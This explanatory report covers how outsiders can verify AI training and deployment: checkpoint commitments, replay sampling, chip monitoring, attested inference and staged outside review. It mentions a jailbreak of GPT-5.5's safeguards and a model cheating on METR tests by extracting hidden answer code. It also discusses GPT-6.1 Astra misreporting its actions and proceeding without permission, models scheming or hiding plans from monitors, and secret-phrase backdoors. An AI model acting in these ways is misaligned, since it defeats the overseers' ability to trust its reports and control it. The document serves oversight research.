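# Verifying AI development and deployment: training checkpoints, inference standards and multiple providers

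## What has to be verified, and the tools for doing it

Verifying AI development and deployment means checking, from outside a company, what it says about its AI systems: how it trained a model, which model answers the public's questions, and whether the safety reviews it promised took place. The field took shape in April 2020, when 59 authors from companies, universities and think tanks proposed a programme for it in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper argued that ethics principles were too vague to hold anyone to, and that developers should instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can check against evidence. It made ten recommendations covering institutions (such as third-party audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure chips), and warned that being able to check claims would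 not by itself make development responsible.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 illustrates what outsiders cannot check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a method that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, acknowledges that AISI could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. It adds that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside experts. That may well be right, but the public has only OpenAI's word for it, as Shakeel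 Hashim wrote in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

A regulator relying on that system card could not verify the training any more than the safeguards. OpenAI describes the training in a few general paragraphs (public, licensed and user-provided data, filtering, then reinforcement learning) and provides nothing to check the description against.

The regulator also could not tell whether the model that outsiders tested is the one now serving the public. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, two weeks before the date on the system card. Nothing suggests that OpenAI swapped anything improperly, but tested and released models sometimes differ. In April 2025 the ranking site LMArena said that the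 Llama 4 Maverick it had ranked was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (The Decoder, 2025).

The test record may also have gaps, which can make it misleading even if every published score is genuine. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the same ranking site let a small group of companies test several model variants in private and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

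### Claims about training, inference and procedure

Computer scientists call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. The prover may be a company answering to a regulator or a state answering to another state. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is useful because it means a decent chance of detection is enough to deter violations.

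Shavit's examples of claims about training include the total computing power used, whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, and what share of the training steps used reinforcement learning. Some claims are negative, such as that a company has not secretly trained another large model. These are much harder to support, because even a perfect record of one training run is no evidence about an undeclared one.

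Inference means running a trained model to produce answers, and the basic claim to verify is that a named model produced a given answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly serving a different model from the one it advertises. The provider may do this to save money, since a smaller or numerically compressed model needs less hardware, or may innocently reroute requests when its servers are busy. The customer usually sees only text. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), if the provider swaps the model for a fraction of requests, no single response reveals the swap. Substitution affects safety as well as billing, because a safety test of one model applies to the public service only if the service runs that model.

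Claims about procedure are claims that the developer ran the tests it promised, reported all of them, and let the results affect the release. The evidence for these claims is inside the company. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, studied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. It found OpenAI's practices fairly reassuring. It also wrote that a future model might have learned to evade the company's monitoring, and that ruling this out would require deep access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not give. Because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, METR asked readers not to treat the study as robust formal oversight, though it reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

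### A verified rule may still be a bad rule

If all these claims could be proved, a verifier would know that a developer had followed a technical rule, such as a limit on training computation or a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills, but not whether the rule protects anyone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave that question open in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They study how to check compliance and treat the choice of good rules as unsolved.

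METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated on the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR regarded neither figure as robust. If a law banned the release of any model with a horizon above 100 hours, a verifier could establish beyond doubt which model METR tested and what it answered, and still be unable to say whether the release was legal.

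### The tools, from the beginning

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many (the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Transformer), but a model with one weight is enough to show how training works. Suppose this model multiplies its input by its weight, and its training set has one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The weight starts at 1, so the model answers 2, which is 4 too low. The update rule adds a tenth of the error times the input, here 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, so the weight becomes 1.8. The next two steps bring it to 2.28 and then 2.568, approaching the correct value of 3.

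A developer who saves the values 1, 1.8 and 2.28 during training has saved three checkpoints. A real checkpoint usually also contains the optimizer state, the running averages of past updates that many training methods need in order to resume. SecureBio uses the word in this sense when it reports results for "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". Policy writers sometimes use it for a point at which somebody must approve a model before work continues. The two are easy to confuse because a developer may well save a checkpoint to submit it for such a review. It is clearer to call the saved weights a "checkpoint" and the decision a "stage review".

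A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the data, but nobody knows a practical way to recover unknown data from a fingerprint or to find two different files that share one.

Publishing a hash therefore creates a commitment. If a developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint on Monday and hands over the file on Friday, the verifier can hash the file and compare the two hashes to see whether it changed. An outsider could discover a short value such as 1.8 by hashing guesses, so the developer adds a long random string before hashing and reveals it later with the data. A commitment keeps the developer from changing a record unnoticed, but it is no evidence that the record was true.

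A long training run may produce thousands of files, and a Merkle tree lets the developer commit to them all with one hash. With four checkpoints A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the hashes of A and B together and those of C and D together. It then hashes those two results into a single root, which it publishes. To show later that C was in the set, it supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier can recompute the root from these without seeing the other three files. For about a million files, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

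Recomputation tests whether the record is true. In the toy example, the verifier takes the checkpoint 1.8, the training example and the update rule, performs one step, and should get 2.28. If the developer had recorded 2.5, the record would be wrong somewhere. Shavit proposes doing this on a large scale. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to the same snapshot. One of the main disputes about checking training from saved checkpoints is whether a developer could invent a false record that passes spot checks.

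Recomputation can fail to match the original result even when everyone is honest, too, because of nondeterminism, which means small differences between runs of the same calculation. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts the large numbers from each other first, it returns 0.1.

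In language models, such differences can lead to different words. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which Horace He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to the same model, set always to choose its most likely next word. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words); then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was server load, which affects how many requests a server processes in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order of the additions. After Horace He rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds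 for work that normally took 26. A provider can therefore remove this source of nondeterminism if it accepts slower processing, although the paper cautions that, for a related calculation, other hardware or software versions may still give different values.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects a computation even from the machine's owner. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of what it has loaded. If an evaluator tested a model file whose hash begins 2cf24dba, a customer can ask the server for an attestation and look for the same hash. The customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that TEEs offer weak protection against skilled physical attacks and are poorly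 suited to the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in a manufacturer. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration has a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier. The verifier hides the balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and the prover says whether they changed places. They repeat this many times. A prover who saw no difference would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the verifier becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red. Similarly, a provider could prove that an answer came from the model behind a published commitment while keeping the weights secret. The obstacle is that producing such a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude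 slower than producing the answer, though participants at the AViD workshop described rapid progress over the past two years.

### Three meanings of "multiple providers"

Each of these tools requires the verifier to trust someone, even if only the author of the checking software. Provider plurality means having several independent suppliers, so that no single one has to be trusted or depended on. The suppliers can be model developers, as when a hospital buys from two rivals. They can also be hosting companies, which run models for customers. *API-TAIL*, for example, tested 26 endpoints serving only two openly available models. Or they can be verifiers, so that METR, SecureBio and AISI all check a developer's claims, rather than a single favoured auditor.

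Having several models, hosts or auditors does not guarantee diversity in what they depend on. Two rival models may run in the same company's data centre, and a flaw in an open model will appear at every host that serves it. Auditors who all depend on the developer for access also share a weakness.

### From idea to legal duty

Proposals in this field range from sketches to products, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Seven levels of status help to keep them apart:

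1. Idea: someone has described what a method would do.
2. Published specification: a written technical design exists that others could build from.
3. Prototype: someone has built it and run it on a small scale.
4. Test by outsiders: people independent of the builders have tried to break it.
5. Production use: real customers or regulators rely on it.
6. Recognised standard: a standards body has adopted the specification.
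7. Legal duty: a law requires it.

Shavit presents the chip-monitoring plan as a high-level design with open problems, which puts it near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic has publicly committed to develop a prototype of provable inference, in which answers are signed in a way that ties them to particular weights, but this too is an idea until the prototype exists. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot recomputation system that the firm is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Testing of this kind is the fourth level, which few methods have reached.

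Methods do not have to move through the levels in order, since legislators can demand evidence that no working tool yet supplies. A single technology can also be at different levels for different uses. Some security features in AI chips are already common because they protect customers' data, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent chip-based checks until research advances substantially.

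## The case for checking training from saved checkpoints

Training a large model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The weights go through thousands or even millions of small updates, each starting from the result of the previous one. Developers already save some of the intermediate weights as checkpoints so that they can resume an interrupted run. If a developer also publishes commitments to these checkpoints, an inspector can, months later, repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and compare the results with the saved checkpoints. This takes perhaps a few percent of the computation used for the whole run.

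### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* for purposes other than regulation. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to help a company that runs its training on other people's machines check that those machines did the work.

In this scheme, the trainer keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the order of the training examples, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published it first.

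The verifier first checks the starting weights. Developers usually draw these at random from a known distribution, and a statistical test can show whether they did. The test detected training after about seven updates of one model and a single update of another, when at least one layer no longer looked random. Without this check, a thief could claim that the stolen final weights were a random start, train for a few more steps, and submit a genuine log of those steps. A trainer who starts from an existing model must also supply that model's log, so the proofs form a chain.

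Next the verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, repeats the logged updates on the logged examples, and measures how far the result is from the next recorded checkpoint. One standard measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Because of nondeterminism, the two will rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold. The threshold has to be larger than the noise in an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between two models that separate parties trained from scratch on the same data.

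Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original, using small image classifiers. They repeated a full run of 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. The copy ended up 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be, which makes a full replay useless as a check. When they repeated single updates, the figure was 0.1%. Software settings that force more repeatable arithmetic reduced the 96% to 57%, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help a larger model. Checks therefore need to replay short segments, which also take less compute than a full run.

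Shorter segments between checkpoints require more storage but let a verifier sample every epoch while repeating less of the training. A developer who saves one checkpoint per epoch, as many do anyway, needs no extra storage, and the re-run error was still tolerable at that spacing. But each segment is then a whole epoch, so a verifier who wants to test one segment from every epoch has to repeat all of the training. In these experiments, an epoch had 390 updates. Saving a checkpoint every 12 updates would let the verifier test one segment per epoch by repeating about 3% of the run, but the developer would have to store about 32 times as many checkpoints.

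The original procedure re-runs the segments in which the weights moved furthest, rather than a random selection, on the theory that a forger who pieces together a false log will leave a large jump somewhere. The security argument is that a thief who has only the final weights must work backwards from them, and that each backward step takes at least as much computation as a training step. Shavit notes that other researchers soon built false logs that evaded the original check, though later schemes have kept the basic procedure of logging and repeating segments.

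### Shavit's training transcript

Shavit's chip-monitoring plan adapts this procedure to laws and arms-control agreements. It has five steps:

1. An international consortium tracks advanced AI chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know how many each developer has.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's worked figures, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and saves a hash of the copy.
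3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and reports hashes of it to the verifier.
4. The verifier picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads off the saved hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer produces the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run behind it. On a small computing cluster that both sides trust, they re-run sampled segments to see whether the transcript leads to the snapshot, and then test the transcript against the rules.

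Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice still contains millions or billions of numbers. Shavit thinks it plausible that nobody could find a second legitimate training history that ends in exactly those numbers. The developer needs a transcript for every sampled snapshot, including those from small runs, because a slice of weights does not show how large the run was.

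Formally, a training transcript is

T = {M, D, W}

where M is the metadata needed to repeat the run (its settings, its random seed and the formula that scores errors), D is the sequence of data batches in order, and W is the set of intermediate checkpoints, including the optimizer state where the training method uses one. Shavit calls the task of checking it "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". A false transcript is one that differs substantially from the true one in its data or its settings. A checking procedure should almost always accept a true transcript, and should cost the verifier no more than some amount of computation J. It should also be hard to fool, in the sense that no forger who spends less than some amount F can pass with more than a set probability. The aim is a small J and a large F.

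This problem is harder than the one Jia and colleagues addressed. Their forger is a thief who has the final weights but not the true log, and who gains nothing unless forging takes less compute than training. Shavit's forger did the training, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to use twice the original compute to hide a forbidden run, so it is no longer enough to show that a forgery takes as much compute as honest training.

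The verifier has some advantages. The developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The rules can require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produced from a short seed, so that a developer cannot report one long run as several short ones. They can also require the developer to commit to M and D before training begins. Nobody yet knows which weights a snapshot will capture, so the developer cannot design a false history that ends at them. It is not obvious how to extend this early commitment to reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the steps in training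 GPT-5.5.

### How many segments the verifier must re-run

Suppose the developer of the single-weight model, whose weight is now 1.8, secretly trains it for one step on a banned example with input 2 and answer 10. The error is 6.4, so the weight moves to 3.08. The developer records 3.08 but claims to have used the permitted example, whose answer is 6. A verifier who repeats this step gets 2.28 and catches the developer. A verifier who repeats only later steps finds nothing wrong, because the developer did use the permitted example for those. The banned example therefore affects every later weight but leaves only one false segment.

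The chance of detection therefore depends on how many segments are false. If a fraction f of them is false, a random draw lands on a true one with probability 1 − f, and k draws all land on true ones with probability of about (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is then about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance hardly depends on the length of the run, and 300 segments are 3% of a run with 10,000 segments but 0.03% of a run with a million. This is the main reason supporters expect checking to take little compute. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for training logs and calculates that 29 draws are enough for a 95% chance of catching a log that is 10% false.

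If one segment in 10,000 is false, though, 300 draws find it only 3% of the time. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to re-run about 9,500 segments, which is nearly the whole run. Spot-checks of files held on someone else's server have the same problem. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese et al., 2011) found that sampling works well for detecting large-scale corruption but badly for detecting the loss of a single block. The paper's solution was to add redundant data so that the owner could rebuild any small part that went missing. Training has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can subtract the effect of one bad segment from the weights that came after it.

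If a training run processes 10 trillion tokens in 10,000 segments, each segment covers a billion tokens, or roughly ten thousand long books. Random re-runs are therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on certain training data or on planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Regulators who want such rules would have to pay for near-complete recomputation, rely on tests of the finished model, or use a check that covers every update. Liu and Sharma (2026) propose such a check in *Training Witnesses*. The trainer produces a signed fingerprint of the weights at each step, which takes up to 19% more time on a model with two billion weights.

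Rules that take a long violation to break are easier to check, although a long violation does not always produce many false segments. A developer could leave a month of training out of the transcript and bridge the gap with one false segment, which random draws would probably miss. But the weights would change enormously in that segment, so re-running the segments with the largest changes, as Jia and colleagues do, should expose it. If the developer spread the change over hundreds of segments to make it less obvious, random draws would be likely to find at least one of them. In Shavit's plan, the chips would also have logged snapshots during the missing month that match no reported transcript. A sensible verifier would combine these checks.

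The arithmetic holds only if the developer cannot see the draws before committing to the whole run. *OVIG* (2026), another design for checking training by replay, has the trainer commit to the endpoints of every interval before anyone samples them. Nguyen and colleagues considered revealing the draws one epoch at a time, so that the developer could delete the other checkpoints and save storage. But they point out that after the last of the k draws, the developer would know that nobody will check the rest of the run and could fabricate it. They suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer cannot use past draws to predict later ones. The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the model the developer submitted. Otherwise a developer could log one run and release the model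 from another.

The formula also assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. If a skilled forger's false segments passed half the time, 300 draws would have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a log that is 1% false.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the standard result that cheating is not worthwhile for someone who wants to stay hidden if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. At a 95% chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. At 3%, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain. That may be realistic for a company that could lose its licence, but it is harder to imagine for a state that expects a decisive military advantage. Cankaya adds that deterrence weakens if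 the cheat can pass off a mismatch as a hardware fault, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling the difference.

Shavit's chip inspections follow the same formula. A run the size of Google's PaLM would occupy 82 Nvidia H100 chips for a year. If the developer owns 1,000 such chips, a randomly chosen one has an 8.2% chance of having taken part, and a chip that took part has about a 95% chance of having logged a snapshot in any given month. Each inspection therefore has about a 7.8% chance of finding evidence, and 29 inspections over the year would detect the run with 90% probability. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, about 3,000 inspections are needed. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect runs of around 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, compared with the roughly 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, and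 the number of inspections grows with the stock and with the speed of each chip. Detection is also guaranteed only for runs at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the permitted first part of a run are not evidence of a violation.

### Which rules a transcript could enforce

A limit on training computation is the most natural rule, since the verifier can calculate the total from the size of the model and the number of updates. The verifier can also read from the settings what share of the updates used reinforcement learning. For rules about data, the verifier can run a program to search all of D for banned material. It uses sampling to check whether the developer actually trained on D.

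When rules require a safety test, the verifier can run it on intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, because the transcript gives the verifier the complete weights inside the trusted cluster. The transcript cannot show that the developer ran the test, but having the verifier run it seems better than having that proof. Shavit also suggests combined rules, for example that a model with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code may not exceed a set score on a given benchmark. Governments could use such findings to require reports, make large runs conditional on approval, or require a developer to add safety training before release.

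*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computation, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future. This is plausible for a cooperative company that keeps good records, but it looks premature for a state determined to cheat, since Shavit leaves the search for a provably secure transcript check to future work.

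A transcript covers only declared training. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which requires accounting for everything that known data centres do and finding hidden ones. They suggest comparing the computation in the declared records with an estimate from power meters and similar sensors. Shavit's chip directory would be incomplete from the start, because the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments may never locate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an adversary could split a large run across several small, innocent-looking data centres, and warns that as methods for distributed training improve, it may be hard to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips.

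Shavit's system also can't detect fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small amount of data), which can change what a model can or will do but uses far too little computation to be picked up. A cooperative developer could extend the chain of logs to cover fine-tuning, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a separate commitment and zero-knowledge proof for this stage. Neither method constrains someone who has copied the weights, and Shavit acknowledges that copying can go undetected once the model exists.

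A transcript also covers only training. Developers can later make the same weights more capable by giving the model tools, or by wrapping it in software that breaks a job into steps and feeds the results back (a scaffold). If a rule caps training computation because computation predicts ability, a better scaffold can raise a compliant model's ability to a level the rule was meant to prevent, without changing the transcript.

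### Committing every checkpoint to an independent body

The most ambitious recent version of the idea comes from Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Cankaya's working paper, dated June 2026, lists rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. One would require developers to commit all checkpoints, and the training data between them, to at least one independent governing body. The body would receive only hashes, so it would learn nothing about the models themselves. The rule also covers scaffolds and everything else developers use to run a model or draw out its abilities, which would close part of the gap at inference.

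The body would need almost no storage for the hashes, but the developer has to keep the checkpoints themselves. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 takes 3.2 terabytes, not counting the optimizer state, and a thousand take 3.2 petabytes. Cankaya thinks that to be politically and commercially acceptable, the whole verification system must cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

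Keeping everything lets inspectors re-examine old records with better software, which sampling during the run does not. A developer who falsifies a checkpoint today could still be caught later, even if current tools miss it. Commitments can also settle later disputes. If a model causes harm in 2028 and its developer says a dangerous ability appeared only in the last week of training, the body can demand the earlier checkpoints, confirm that they match the hashes, and test them.

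Commitments alone cannot show that the records are genuine or complete, so Cankaya also relies on separate monitoring inside data centres, with devices that record traffic between the machines and the outside world. Cankaya also asserts that verifying only totals, such as the computation used in a training run, would do little to prevent covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of AI work. Sampling is poorly suited to providing that evidence, because its arithmetic gives the most assurance about totals and the least about a single short segment.

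The proposal is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. It does not settle where the verifier would be located. But a company could begin without a treaty. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible developers voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts and help one another check them. This would show whether the method works on real training runs.

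## The case for outside review at each stage of development

A complete and honest training transcript would show how a developer made a model, but not whether the model is safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been less truthful than its predecessor about what it had done and too ready to proceed with tasks without permission, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An inspector could have re-run every segment of its training and matched every hash without discovering either problem.

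Supporters of outside review argue that qualified people who do not work for the developer should examine the model and its training at set stages, before development continues.

### What a training-run assessment covers

A training-run assessment is an outside study of how a developer trained a model, as well as of the finished model. It concentrates on post-training, the phase after the model has learned to predict text, when developers fine-tune it on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a training environment, such as a folder of broken code with tests to pass. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The record of one attempt is called a rollout.

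Advocates of these assessments classify them by what the developer must hand over. In the least intrusive kind, a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate checkpoints but sees no training data. The developer could start right away by running a fixed set of the assessor's tests and returning the results. Letting the assessor query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers is more useful. Either way, the assessor needs to read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

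In a data inspection, the assessor reads the fine-tuning examples, the environments and graders, and, with the deepest access, the rollouts. This can establish whether training rewarded a bad behaviour. A model that fakes obedience in a researcher's artificial scenario is worrying, but one that did so in its real training and scored well is much worse, because training will have strengthened the habit. An inspection may also locate the cause. A developer can easily remove one bad dataset, but not a slight incentive spread across hundreds of environments.

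A process review examines what the developer noticed during the training run and what it changed in response. Suppose a developer finds alarming sentences in the chain of thought and fine-tunes the model on more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but doing it after every alarm comes close to training the model to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it is doing. An assessor who saw only the datasets could miss this pattern.

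### Why the last checkpoint may not be enough

Examining earlier checkpoints is useful for properties that are easier to detect midway through training than at the end. The main candidate is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. For properties that are easy to test, the model's history hardly matters. If a model used slurs halfway through training and no longer does, tests of the final version can confirm that it has stopped.

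A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and nobody can follow its reasoning. Advocates expect neither to be true early in reinforcement learning, when the model still has to work out in writing how to satisfy a grader while keeping its own goal, and sometimes misjudges whether anyone is watching. Further training removes this evidence. Graders penalise clumsy misbehaviour, which may leave a model that waits for safer opportunities. Length penalties discourage the model from spelling out a strategy it has already mastered. Training for a polite, harmless tone can also affect the chain of thought, and the developer may remove whatever still looks bad.

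Suppose a training run has five saved checkpoints. An assessor gives each one the same 1,000 tasks and counts how often the chain of thought contains a plan to behave well only until training ends. The counts, in order, are 0, 40, 120, 15 and 0. Someone who tested only the last checkpoint would normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But that calculation assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as elsewhere, which a scheming model would not.

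The series shows that the model used to reason this way and that something after the third checkpoint stopped it from writing the plan down, though it does not prove that the final model is scheming. The assessor can ask for the training data from that interval alone. If the developer found and repaired a grader that rewarded deception, the fall from 120 to 15 is fairly reassuring. If it added thousands of examples of wholesome-sounding reasoning, the final zero means very little.

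There is little evidence that scheming in real models is visible during training and much harder to see afterwards. Nobody has yet watched a coherent schemer emerge in ordinary training. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic do reason about their graders, but this seems to increase as training goes on, which suggests that such reasoning is readable but not that it fades. Apollo Research's tests of covert behaviour may hint at fading, since GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, possibly because it no longer needed to think about it in words. Even advocates put the chance of this pattern at only somewhat more than half. Reviewing a series of checkpoints would probably not help if scheming arose before post-training, and it would be unnecessary if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings.

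Deliberate tampering is a simpler case. A developer could train a model to secretly serve someone's interests, or to conceal an ability unless the user types a secret phrase. Anyone testing the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but it has to appear somewhere in the training data. A developer who planted it would leave that data out of what it shows the assessor, so checking the data for tampering depends on a complete record of the training, which random re-runs cannot guarantee.

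### Who reviews models now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into three stages: research, in which models run in isolated environments; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. Under the framework it published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

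OpenAI has begun to require written arguments before training continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI has since November required staff to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

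These reviews sometimes stop a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff used a model built for long tasks and ran into new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access. This is a good reason to have a staff-use stage, but also a reason to doubt the review that comes before it.

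Until recently, outsiders saw little of this beyond system cards and pre-release versions of the models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. METR has a six-person team at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on November 16. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. They will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of OpenAI's interventions during training, so the pilot includes some of each kind of training-run assessment. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce the quality of its alignment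 tests, and Goodfire the internal workings of its models.

Outsiders now have much more access than before, though still much less than an employee has. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only staff use. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the pre-approved list.

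### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of what outside review can achieve. In the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably contain most of the harm from lesser kinds. One supporting claim is that the particular training processes it used were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment. A training-run assessment could test that claim directly.

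METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report and call their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text.

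The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

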